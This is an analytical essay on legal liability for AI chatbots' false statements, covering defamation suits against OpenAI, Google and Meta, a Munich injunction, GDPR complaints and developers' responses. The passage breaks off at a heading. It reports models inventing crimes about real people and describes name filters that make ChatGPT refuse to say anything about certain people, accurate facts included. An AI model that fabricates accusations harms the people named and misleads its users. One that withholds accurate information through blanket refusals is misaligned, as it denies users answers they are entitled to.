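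Ordinary users need a much shorter warning, shown when they might make a mistake. When the employer types in an applicant's name, the chatbot could display a warning that it often gets facts about private individuals wrong, and show sources next to each claim. Like the Yelp alerts, this warning would appear only where there was a particular reason for concern. The developer would have to measure errors by subject to know when to show it, using the same tests that produce the detailed figures.

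This design is a reasonable guess based on several separate findings, and it needs its own trial. Blanchard and colleagues point out that none of the studies they reviewed varied the subject of the answers, so we don't know whether people would become more careful about the risky subjects. A trial should record whether people check the flagged answers and catch the errors, as well as how much they say they trust the chatbot. It should also run long enough to show whether they start to ignore the message, as we would expect from accumulation. Even if the design worked, it would protect the applicant only when the employer checked the answer.

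## Which false statements can a lawsuit reach?

A published error rate depends on an employer reading the warning. A lawsuit doesn't, but it needs a claimant who knows about the false statement, can show that it did harm and is willing to go to court. Most errors that factuality tests count have no such claimant. Even a man whom a chatbot falsely calls a murderer may lose, because he has to prove much more than that the story is false.

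### What a claimant has to prove

In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware case about Google's AI, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) lists five elements of defamation. The statement must be defamatory, reach a third party, refer to the claimant, be something the third party would understand as defamatory, and cause injury. The claimant must also show that the defendant was at fault. A public figure must show actual malice, while a private person usually needs to show only negligence, meaning that a reasonable publisher would have taken more care.

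If the Norwegian's prospective employer had asked ChatGPT about him and American law applied, the man could easily show that the murder story was false, and the employer would count as a third party. He would then have to show that OpenAI had been careless, perhaps by releasing a model that it knew invented crimes, and that the story had caused him a loss. If the employer had already chosen somebody else, the story didn't keep him from getting the job. In the real incident, the only reader we know of was the man himself, so an American claim would probably fail for lack of a third party.

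Eugene Volokh, an American free-speech scholar, argued in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that existing law can deal with defamatory AI output. Software has no state of mind, so proving actual malice would depend on what the company's employees knew. If someone told them about a specific falsehood and they let the model keep producing it, a court could find actual malice. A private person could instead argue that the design was careless, for example because the company didn't check whether quotations in the output existed. Volokh didn't think a general warning would excuse the company, just as calling a story a rumour doesn't excuse a newspaper.

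A law known as Section 230 may also protect American developers. It generally prevents people from suing an online service over information that somebody else provided, but lawyers dispute whether it covers generated text. Volokh thinks it doesn't, because the company's own program composes the words. A developer could reply that the program only rearranges what other people wrote, at a user's request. Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Adams to dismiss Starbuck's case, so her ruling doesn't settle the question.

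### A reader who didn't believe it

The first major American decision went against the claimant on almost every point. Inforrm, a media-law blog, recounts how the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary that accused Mark Walters, a radio host with no connection to the lawsuit, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company on three grounds.

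The first was that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the summary as fact. Riehl knew ChatGPT's limits, had seen several warnings during his research, and concluded that the accusation was false before doing anything with it.

The second was fault. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such mistakes, and Walters offered no expert of his own. Cason found no negligence. She also found no actual malice, because there was "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this output would probably be false, as quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank.

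The third was harm. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that Walters conceded he had suffered no actual damages. He couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction. Courts sometimes presume damages, but because the accusation concerned a matter of public interest, he would have needed to prove actual malice to get them.

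A case with one sceptical reader and no loss is little guide to what would happen with a credulous reader and a large loss. The court's reasoning about warnings, in particular, depends on Riehl having been the reader. In the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, general warnings often failed to stop people relying on a chatbot. Inforrm expects the court's assumption to become harder to sustain as people trust AI more.

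The finding on negligence could matter much more to later claimants. If courts judge care by comparison with the rest of the industry, a developer slightly better than its rivals is careful enough, however many falsehoods its model produces. The ruling would then encourage companies to keep up with competitors, which may not require much if they are all doing badly. AEI is more optimistic and welcomes the ruling as an incentive for every company to reduce falsehoods. *When ChatGPT Lies* (Pope and Levine-Patton, 2026), a law firm's advice to claimants, suggests that courts don't want to impose what would effectively be strict liability while the technology is immature.

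### 2,843,917 readers, according to the chatbot

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, appears to have a stronger case. His complaint lists 22 false statements that Google's AI tools produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. According to these statements, several women had accused him of sexual assault, an ex-wife who doesn't exist had obtained restraining orders against him, and he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not claim that any of this is true. On 24 July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case.

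Google argued that Starbuck hadn't identified anyone who received the statements. He had mentioned two unnamed people who asked him about things Google's AI had told them, and a chatbot-generated figure of 2,843,917 users who had received falsehoods about him. Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe this one output after calling so many others fabrications. The objection seems right, since a chatbot can invent a statistic about its users as easily as a criminal conviction. But Delaware judges let a claim proceed if success is merely possible, and Adams wouldn't rule out that the figure was accurate.

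She took the same approach to fault. Both sides accept for now that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must eventually prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the people at Google responsible for the statements acted with actual malice. His best evidence is probably two letters that Google's legal department received on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements. This is how Volokh would prove actual malice, but Adams hadn't seen the letters and didn't know which falsehoods they named. If Starbuck had complained about one invented crime and the model then produced a different one, Google could say it didn't know about the second. Models rarely repeat themselves exactly, so other claimants are likely to have this problem too.

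Google also relied on its warnings to users, as OpenAI had. Adams declined to consider them at this stage because she had no evidence of what they said or who had seen them. She accepted Starbuck's account of emotional distress as harm, including his fear that someone would attack his family. He didn't yet need to show a financial loss.

The ruling lets Starbuck seek evidence from Google but does not decide whether Google is liable. The Georgia court also refused to dismiss Walters's claim, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, but he lost after both sides had gathered their evidence.

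### Customers who cancelled

In late 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued Wolf River. If the company can prove this account, then unlike Walters, it can show that readers believed the statement and acted on it, and that it lost money as a result.

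Wolf River sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. Google moved the case to federal court, but in January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan found that it had acted too late and sent the case back. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, considers Wolf River's economic losses a considerable strength of its case. Wolf River still has to prove fault, and the judge did not decide whether Google was liable.

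In a newer case, the errors allegedly continued after a complaint. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, says Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. One summary cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, but Keene says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, alleging that false summaries were still appearing in late September 2026, long after he had told Google about them. He hasn't yet proved any of this. If he does, Google will find it harder than OpenAI did to argue that nobody at the company could have known about the errors.

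### Munich: whose words are they?

Two Munich publishing companies had a much easier route under German law. When someone searched for their online shop and accepted Google's suggestion to add the word for "scam", an AI Overview answered yes and said the business was known for dubious practices. It described subscription traps and linked the publishers to unrelated firms. One of its sources was a law firm's warning about a different business.

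On 28 May LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making most of these claims. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The publishers didn't have to prove negligence or actual malice because the German rule the court applied lets courts order anyone who directly causes an unlawful interference to stop it, even if they weren't at fault. The court also put the burden on Google to prove that several of the damaging factual claims were true. The publishers asked only for an injunction, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google would owe damages on the same facts.

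The main dispute was over whose statement it was. German courts have generally held search engines responsible for other people's pages only after somebody alerts them to an obvious violation. Google wanted the same treatment for its overviews. The court refused for several reasons:

- The overview answered the question in its own words and structure, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.
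- Google could check an overview against those pages without contacting their owners.
- People need search engines to find their way around the internet, but they can manage without AI summaries.
- Victims would otherwise have nobody to sue over a falsehood that no website had published.

Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The Munich court compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A newspaper is responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The court added that the overview wouldn't be much use if everyone had to check every link. This reasoning is nearly the opposite of the first ground in *Walters*, although Riehl had seen explicit warnings, while the Munich court found nothing in the overview to suggest that it might be unreliable.

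By the time of the hearing, Google's overview had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publishers with the dubious firm. The court still granted the injunction because Google had made no binding promise and its system might produce the old claims again.

The order is interim, and Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging, citing rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication, and the Hamm case can go to Germany's highest civil court. But four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains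 that the Berlin judges thought users would understand the text as a summary of other people's websites. The claims rested on different laws, so both decisions could stand, but the judges disagreed about how an ordinary user understands an AI answer.

### When the victim is the user

In the defamation cases, the model's output included a false statement about the claimant. Someone who follows wrong advice about a drug or a tax rule has to bring a different claim, usually negligence. They must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused their loss.

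Such a claim succeeded in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer whose grandmother had died that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. A tribunal in British Columbia found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The duty of care was clear because the airline was answering its own customer about its own prices. A developer whose general chatbot gives the same wrong answer about another company's prices has a more distant relationship with the customer.

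American courts have been reluctant to hold publishers responsible for bad advice, even when it causes serious injury. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. An AI developer would surely cite this case. A patient harmed by a model's advice could answer that the publisher did not write the encyclopedia, whereas the developer's model composes the advice, often in response to the patient's own symptoms. Pope and Levine-Patton also suggest product liability and consumer protection claims, depending on the facts.

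Causation is another obstacle. If a chatbot quotes a nurse five times the correct dose and the nurse administers it without checking, the hospital and the developer will each blame the other. The patient may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

### Careless speech

Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell are concerned with errors that seldom lead to legal claims. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024), they use "careless speech" to mean plausible, confident output that contains factual inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. Each instance may do very little damage, but they argue that the damage accumulates and could degrade science, education and the shared facts on which democratic debate depends.

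| Error | Likely claimant | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A false lawsuit that drives away a firm's customers | The firm | Proving fault |
| A false crime attributed to a named person | That person | Finding out, then proving fault and harm |
| A wrong dose that injures a patient | The patient | Proving a duty of care and tracing the injury to the answer |
| A wrong tax deadline that leads to a $100 fine | The taxpayer, in theory | A lawsuit costs more than the fine |
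| An invented source in a student's essay | Almost nobody | Little measurable loss, and the student could have checked |
| A slight bias repeated to millions of people | Nobody | No identifiable victim |

Volokh and the Oxford researchers address different rows of this table, so they don't really contradict each other. Existing law may be adequate when a model invents a criminal conviction for someone, yet do nothing about a made-up footnote. Better defamation rules wouldn't help with the footnote either, because such errors, like a wrong date for a battle, don't defame anyone.

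Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell found that European law contained only limited duties to tell the truth, mostly for particular sectors. They propose a new duty for model providers, based partly on a German case about defamatory autocomplete suggestions in Google's search box. The Munich court considered that case but held that an AI Overview goes well beyond autocomplete. Its own ruling covers only statements that injured particular companies. A duty covering careless speech in general would require someone to decide what is true on subjects where nobody has sued, which carries the risk of political capture that Evans and colleagues described. The long-term damage from careless speech is also a prediction, and a court would want a measurable loss, so there is reason to doubt that private lawsuits could enforce such a duty even if the prediction is correct.

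### A complaint about a birthday

Europeans can also challenge errors about themselves without proving damage to their reputation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires personal data to be accurate and lets people ask for corrections. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure, an error unlikely to support a defamation claim. According to noyb, OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date, saying it couldn't block the date without also blocking other information about him.

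In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint in Norway for the man whom ChatGPT had accused of murder. The invented story correctly gave his home town and the number of his children, among other details, which would have made it more convincing to anyone who knew him. noyb argued that a notice saying ChatGPT can make mistakes doesn't satisfy the duty of accuracy. It asked the Norwegian authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and adjust its model. The complaint didn't require the man to find an employer who had read the story.

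This route depends on a regulator's willingness to act. It covers only living people, so the Munich publishers couldn't use it because they are companies. It also doesn't cover careless speech on history or medicine unless the error is about a living person.

### What would a developer expect to pay?

To estimate the expected damages in Shavell's theory, multiply the number of false statements by the shares that victims discover, sue over and win, and then by the average award. Every number in this table is illustrative:

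| | False crimes about named people | Small errors in everyday answers |
|---|---|---|
| False statements per year | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Share that victims discover | 2% | 10% |
| Share of those that lead to a lawsuit | 5% | 1 in a million |
| Share of lawsuits won | 20% | 10% |
| Lawsuits won per year | 2 | 1 |
| Average award | $200,000 | $1,000 |
| **Expected damages** | **$400,000** | **$1,000** |
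| Average harm per statement | $5,000 | $2 |
| Total harm | $50 million | $200 million |

In the first column, the developer pays for less than 1% of the harm it causes. The average award is much higher than the average harm because the people who sue and win tend to be those who lost the most. In the second column, the total harm is four times as large and the developer pays almost nothing.

Since the factors multiply, doubling any of them doubles the expected damages, but some could rise further than others. In the first column, if claimants won every case, that change alone would increase damages fivefold, to $2 million. If instead everyone who discovered a falsehood sued, damages would reach $8 million, and if every victim discovered it, $20 million. Under these assumptions, low discovery limits defamation damages the most. For small errors, the main limit is how few victims sue, because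 hardly anyone goes to court over $2.

Those are upper limits. If more people found out, many of the extra cases would be weak, and the shares that led to lawsuits and to wins would fall. Helping more people find out is also hard, because the model may give different answers to the same question. If a chatbot repeats a false accusation in 5% of its answers about a woman, she has a 95% chance of missing it if she asks once, and still about a 36% chance if she asks 20 times.

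One very large award could matter more than any of this. If one successful claim in 100 brought $50 million and the rest brought $200,000, the average award would be about $698,000, more than three times what it would be if every claim brought $200,000. A business that lost thousands of customers is more likely to win such an award than a private individual.

Legal fees may be a larger expense than damages. The first column implies ten lawsuits a year. If each cost $500,000 to defend, the developer would spend $5 million on lawyers and $400,000 on damages. The calculation also leaves out injunctions, which were all the Munich publishers asked for.

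## How do developers respond to lawsuits over false statements?

Even a developer that expects to pay little in damages has reason to avoid injunctions and lawyers' bills. It can make its model more accurate about everyone, or it can deal only with the person who complained. Most known responses do the second, and several came before anyone had sued.

### Six names that stopped ChatGPT

Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, helped expose a bribery scandal, but in 2023 ChatGPT produced false claims that he had gone to prison over it. His lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the error. Hood never sued, according to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of AI defamation disputes. eDiscovery Today's *Names That Break ChatGPT* (2024) quotes an Ars Technica report that the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements.

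The filter blocked true statements about Hood as well as false ones. By mid-2023 ChatGPT cut off its reply whenever his name came up, and in late 2024 users found that five other names had the same effect: Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, David Mayer and Guido Scorza. 404 Media tested three of them and got an error message wherever in the conversation the name appeared. An employer could not have used ChatGPT to learn anything about an applicant named David Faber.

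The filter stops the model's output before the user sees it, according to a copy of the Ars Technica report in the AI Incident Database. Willison (2024) pointed out in *3rd December 2024* that the filter didn't apply to the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. So the filter had not made the model more accurate about Hood, and a recruitment tool built on the API could presumably still have described him as a convict.

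Legal threats explain only some of the six names that ChatGPT blocked. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists the likely reasons. Hood had threatened to sue. Turley, a law professor, had complained publicly that ChatGPT had invented things about him. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had used European privacy law to ask OpenAI to delete his data. Zittrain, another law professor, hadn't complained and didn't know why he was on the list, and nobody could explain why Faber was. OpenAI unblocked Mayer while journalists were still writing about him, for reasons that remain unclear.

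### Meta settles, and Google withdraws Gemma

Robby Starbuck, the activist now suing Google, sued Meta earlier, in April 2025, because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. According to his complaint, quoted by Fortune, Meta let the false statements continue for months after he reported them, then removed his name from the chatbot's written answers. After he sued, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologised publicly and admitted that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem".

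Starbuck and Meta settled on 8 August 2025, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias and hallucinations. In a joint statement quoted by Duffy for CNN, they said Meta had made "tremendous strides" in accuracy since it began talking to him. This is the best evidence that a lawsuit over false statements led to a general improvement, but it is weak because the statement gave no error rates and both parties had an interest in making the settlement sound worthwhile. Starbuck hoped his work with Meta would set an industry standard, but according to his later lawsuit, Google's AI was also placing him at the Capitol riot a week after the settlement.

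Google's best-known response was to remove Gemma, its family of open models, from AI Studio, its website for developers. On 31 October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn published a letter claiming that Gemma had produced false allegations of sexual misconduct against her. Google announced the removal within hours, as Whitwam (2025) reports in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*, but was vague about the reason.

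Starbuck had sued Google nine days earlier, partly over Gemma, and Blackburn had questioned a Google representative about his case at a Senate hearing. The lawsuit may have contributed, but the timing suggests that Blackburn had more influence. The Senate can regulate Google, and she didn't need to prove actual malice to get the company's attention.

The withdrawal was also narrow. Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) notes that developers could still use Gemma through the API, and that Google said in its defence that it had never meant consumers to ask the model factual questions. As with OpenAI's name filter, the public lost access while businesses could keep building products with the same model. Three weeks later, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office complained that Google had still not given her a meaningful answer.

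### What Google changed for the Munich publishers

The Munich judgment records in unusual detail how Google responded to a complaint. The two publishers' lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February 2026 about the AI Overviews that called their business a scam. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address, so the lawyer used its online form. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

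The old text was gone before the judgment in May. LG München I records Google's explanation that a revision through machine learning had removed it, which leaves open whether anyone at Google had acted on the complaint. The correction came before the injunction, so the injunction can't have caused it, but the complaint or the court case might have.

We don't know whether Google has changed anything else since. It told The Decoder that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way AI Overviews work. The injunction prohibits only a list of claims about two companies, so Google could comply by showing no AI Overview when someone searches for either of them.

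The table compares these cases with that of James Keene, who is suing Google in Illinois over AI Overviews that described him as a murderer.

| Complaint | What happened next | Likely source of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Hood's legal threat to OpenAI, by early April 2023 | Filter agreed in April 2023, within his deadline | Threat of a lawsuit |
| Starbuck's reports to Meta, months before April 2025 | Name removed from written answers, then a settlement in August 2025 | Private complaints, then a lawsuit |
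| Blackburn's letter to Google, 31 October 2025 | Gemma withdrawn from AI Studio the same day | Politics, with a related lawsuit pending |
| Munich publishers' letter to Google, 2 February 2026 | Similar text on 10 February, different text by the judgment on 28 May | Unclear |
| Keene's first complaint to Google, 27 May 2025 | A private apology, he alleges, but a false life sentence again on 15 June 2026 | A lawsuit pending since 2025, with no lasting correction if he is right |

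Keene has not proved his allegations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the amended complaint attributes the original statements to an "unknown error" that Google admitted privately. If that is accurate, Google knew about the false claim of a life sentence for more than a year and still hadn't reliably prevented it.

Starbuck alleges an even longer delay. According to Adams's summary of his complaint, he first alerted Google in December 2023, after its chatbot tied him to a white supremacist. An employee contacted him that day, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had just resigned. Correcting the 2023 falsehood would not have prevented the 22 later statements he is suing over.

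### Why blocking a name is cheap

A model can generate a new false accusation each time someone asks about a person, so a developer that deletes one may soon face another. Filtering out the person's name blocks all of them without retraining the model, and very few users will notice. Making the model more accurate about people is much harder, because most people appear rarely or never in its training data. The developer would have to train the model to detect which facts it lacks, or have the system check each claim against a source.

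The rough estimate in the previous section shows how this affects a developer's incentives. There, victims discovered 200 of a model's 10,000 false accusations a year and sued over ten, at a cost to the developer of $5.4 million. Suppose it could block a complainant's name for $1,000 or spend $20 million a year to halve false accusations against everyone:

| | Block everyone who complains | Halve false accusations |
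|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Lawsuits avoided | Up to 10 | 5 |
| Legal costs saved | Up to $5.4 million | $2.7 million |
| False accusations prevented | About 200 at most | 5,000 |

Blocking saves the developer up to twice as much as the general improvement does, at a hundredth of the price, but leaves at least 98% of the false accusations in place. If the developer has already blocked everyone likely to sue, the general improvement saves it almost nothing in legal costs. In practice, blocking won't prevent every lawsuit. Starbuck sued Meta after it removed his name, because he could still claim for the harm already done.

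A developer may also want its model to refuse some questions even when it knows the answer. Suppose a correct answer about Hood earns OpenAI one cent, and a false one carries a 1% chance of a lawsuit costing $500,000. The expected cost of a false answer is then $5,000, or 500,000 times the gain from a correct one. Under the scoring rule described earlier, a model facing that penalty should answer only if it is more than 99.9998% sure. Refusing carries no such penalty, because Hood would have little basis to sue over an error message.

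That refusal doesn't make the model more honest. An honest abstention tells the user that the model lacks the information, whereas the name filter hid the model's accurate information along with its false claims. It also hid Hood's role in exposing the scandal, which he presumably wanted people to know about.

Warnings are another inexpensive response. In January 2026 Google told the judge in Keene's case that because of its disclaimers, ordinary users wouldn't take AI Overviews as statements of fact, according to Mealey's. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's memo *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) advises AI companies to set up a complaints procedure and to warn users when an output may be unreliable, particularly when the model can't open a document the user has asked about. Such specific warnings would make a model more honest, whereas a general disclaimer under every answer would not. A model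 that responds "I can't open this file" instead of inventing a summary isn't overstating its confidence.

### Have models become more careful about people?

The ideal evidence would be error and refusal rates on questions about real people, measured before and after a complaint, but we know of no developer that has published them. The closest evidence is from PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about people. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the radio host Mark Walters had been suing the company for almost two years. Yet on PersonQA, o3 was wrong about twice as often as the older o1 and abstained much less.

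This is only weak evidence that lawsuits don't work. Walters had suffered no financial loss, and OpenAI won the case a month later, so the company may never have felt much pressure. PersonQA also doesn't measure false accusations specifically. But there were fewer abstentions, when we would expect more if the lawsuit had made OpenAI more cautious about people in general.

Later models may well be more accurate about people, since they have improved on other factuality tests. But competition for customers, rather than lawsuits, could explain the improvement.

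### What lawsuits did to doctors

Malpractice lawsuits are much older than lawsuits over AI falsehoods, and economists have studied how doctors respond to them. A doctor who fears a lawsuit might take more care, or might practice defensive medicine by ordering extra tests that protect the doctor without helping the patient. Blocking a name to prevent a lawsuit is a bit like defensive medicine.

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied records of elderly Medicare patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. They compared changes in states that had passed laws directly reducing what doctors might have to pay, for example by capping damages, with changes in other states. Hospital spending fell by 5% to 9% in the states with these laws, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. The threat of lawsuits had apparently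 led doctors to provide treatment that did patients little good.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied care for active-duty members of the US military, who couldn't sue over negligent care in military hospitals. Their families could sue, and so could service members treated in civilian hospitals. When the military closed hospitals on some bases, patients moved into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. Comparisons of these groups suggested that immunity from lawsuits cut inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

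In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) studied five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. They tracked mishaps that hospitals can often prevent, such as infections and objects left inside patients after surgery. Safety gradually got worse compared with states that had not introduced caps, even for mishaps that seldom lead to lawsuits. This suggests that the threat of being sued had been making hospitals more careful in general.

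The results may conflict less than they seem. The first two studies measured how much treatment patients got and whether they fared worse, while Zabinski and Black counted specific errors that might be too rare to change overall death rates. The military comparison could also miss precautions that protect everyone in a hospital. If a surgical team counts its instruments because the families of service members can sue, it will probably count them for the service members too. Comparing the two groups of patients would then show no difference, even if lawsuits prompted the counting.

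The AI equivalent of counting surgical instruments would be running a check on every answer. If Zabinski and Black are right, a fairly small number of lawsuits might lead to such checks, since malpractice claims are rare too. Localio, Lawthers and colleagues (1991), in *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries in New York hospitals led to a claim.

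Malpractice law penalises some omissions as well as mistakes. A doctor who ignores a patient's chest pain can be liable for the heart attack that follows, but a developer faces no such claim when its chatbot declines to discuss a mayor. Fear of lawsuits often leads doctors to do more than they need to, whereas it will tend to lead developers to make their models do less. A developer can also add a filter that protects only the people who have threatened to sue. A hospital can't do this, so it has more reason to improve care for everyone. Patients also usually know that they have been in hospital, while a person whom a chatbot makes false statements about may never have used one, and so may not know about the statements.

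### Could bigger claims make general fixes cheaper?

The best argument for tort law is that developers have blocked individual names only because the claims have been few and small. A filter with six names is barely noticeable, but one with 60,000 would also block many people who share those names, and users would complain. Each claim also gives the developer notice that its model invents crimes. After a few thousand claims, a jury might regard one more blocked name as proof that the company knew about the general problem and chose not to fix it. That could support punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant.

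Suppose blocking names prevents only half of the lawsuits in the earlier example, because the other claimants sue over harm already done. A general fix that halves false accusations would then halve the remaining lawsuits, saving a quarter of the original legal costs. That saving would justify spending $20 million a year on the fix only if the original costs reached $80 million, about 15 times the $5.4 million in the example. Costs that high are possible. Wolf River Electric, the solar company that lost customers after a false AI Overview, claims damages of between $110 million and $210 million, according to Quinn Emanuel. But a court may award far less, because the company's documented losses from cancelled contracts are in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

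A duty of care over design could work even without enormous damages. A court would ask whether Google had taken reasonable care in building AI Overviews, rather than whether it had corrected a statement about one company. The Munich judges came close to this approach when they noted that Google could compare an overview with the pages it cites. Such a check would also protect companies that had never complained, and a court that expected this check would not be satisfied with blocking two publishers' names.

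Large liability recently changed a product, though the case didn't involve false statements. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay US states about $17 billion, roughly 8% of its 2025 revenue based on PBS figures, over claims that its platforms harmed teenagers. Open Markets Institute's *Statement on Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement* (2026) credits the deal with forcing design changes that Meta had resisted for years. Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that Meta will still make its money by holding young people's attention. The states sued on behalf of very large numbers of people, which individual victims of a chatbot's falsehoods can't easily do.

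Larger claims could still lead developers to choose the wrong general fix. A developer that feared an $80 million bill might train its model to refuse every question about whether a named person has committed a crime. That would prevent nearly all the false accusations and cost much less than making the answers accurate. But a reporter checking a politician's real conviction would get no answer, and the model would be no better at identifying questions it can't answer accurately. A court that imposed a duty of care would need to consider how many correct answers the developer had given up to meet it.

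Researchers could test which kind of fix a lawsuit produces by asking a model about people who have complained and similar people who haven't, before and after the complaints. Suppose the model initially invents a crime in 10% of its answers about each group. If the rate then drops to zero for the complainants but stays at 10% for the others, the developer has patched only the complainants' names. If it drops to 2% for both groups and the model gives as many correct answers as before, the improvement is general. The researchers should ask the same questions through the API, where OpenAI's filter didn't apply.

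Showing that liability caused the improvement would also require a comparison like the ones between American states. If the Munich ruling survives the appeal, Google will face stricter liability for AI Overviews about German companies than for those about Swiss ones, for example. If errors about German companies then fell faster, including errors about companies that had never complained, that would be good evidence that liability reduces errors. But Google might improve its checks everywhere at once. The comparison would then show no difference, and only Google's internal records could show whether the ruling was the reason.

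## Does disclosure weaken or strengthen a lawsuit?

Both sides in a lawsuit might use an error rate that the developer has published. The developer can argue that by publishing the figure, it warned people not to trust the chatbot, while a victim can argue that the figure proves the developer knew the chatbot was dangerous and released it anyway.

### Why warnings helped in Georgia and not in Munich

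OpenAI's warnings helped it defeat the radio host Mark Walters, while the Munich judges rejected Google's argument that people know not to trust AI blindly. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the Georgia court asked whether a reader could reasonably take ChatGPT's output as describing actual facts about Walters. The reader in question was the journalist Frederick Riehl, who had seen specific warnings as well as general disclaimers. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) describes messages telling him that ChatGPT couldn't open the link he had given it and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the lawsuit he was asking about. Those messages gave him good reason to doubt that particular summary. The court relied on both kinds of warning, so we can't tell whether the general disclaimers would have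 been enough.

LG München I (2026) instead considered ordinary searchers, who were not shown such messages. The claimants also had different things to prove. In Georgia, Walters needed to show that OpenAI was at fault, and the warnings also served as evidence that it had been careful. The Munich publishers wanted an order to stop the claims, which did not require them to prove fault, so Google could have lost even if it had been very careful.

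Walters had argued that disclaimers shouldn't count for much. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes him comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may not be true and then tells it anyway. According to Eric Goldman's blog, there is no point in bringing such cases if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat liability. Other courts may not let disclaimers defeat liability. Blanchard and colleagues note that a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, even though the correct refund policy was elsewhere on the airline's website.

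### Would a number protect more than a notice?

A low published error rate undermines the defence that nobody would have believed a false answer, because it gives readers reason to think the answer in front of them is probably right. Publishing the rate may therefore protect a developer no better than the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes", even though the rate looks more informative.

An average error rate can also badly understate the error rate among the answers that lead to lawsuits. Suppose employers ask a chatbot about 1,000 job applicants, five of whom have a criminal conviction. The chatbot correctly reports four of the five convictions, misses one, and invents crimes for ten other people. Its 11 mistakes amount to an error rate of 1.1%, but ten of its 14 accusations, or 71%, are false. An employer who had read the published rate would be almost certain that an accusation was true,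 when it was more likely to be false.

A more useful and more honest warning, shown next to the accusation, would be "Most of the crimes this chatbot attributes to private individuals are invented". It would probably protect the developer better than the 1.1% figure, because it gives the employer a reason to doubt that particular accusation. But if the developer displayed the warning and left the model unchanged, it would give victims evidence that it knew about the problem.

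### Knowing that a model errs, and knowing that a statement is false

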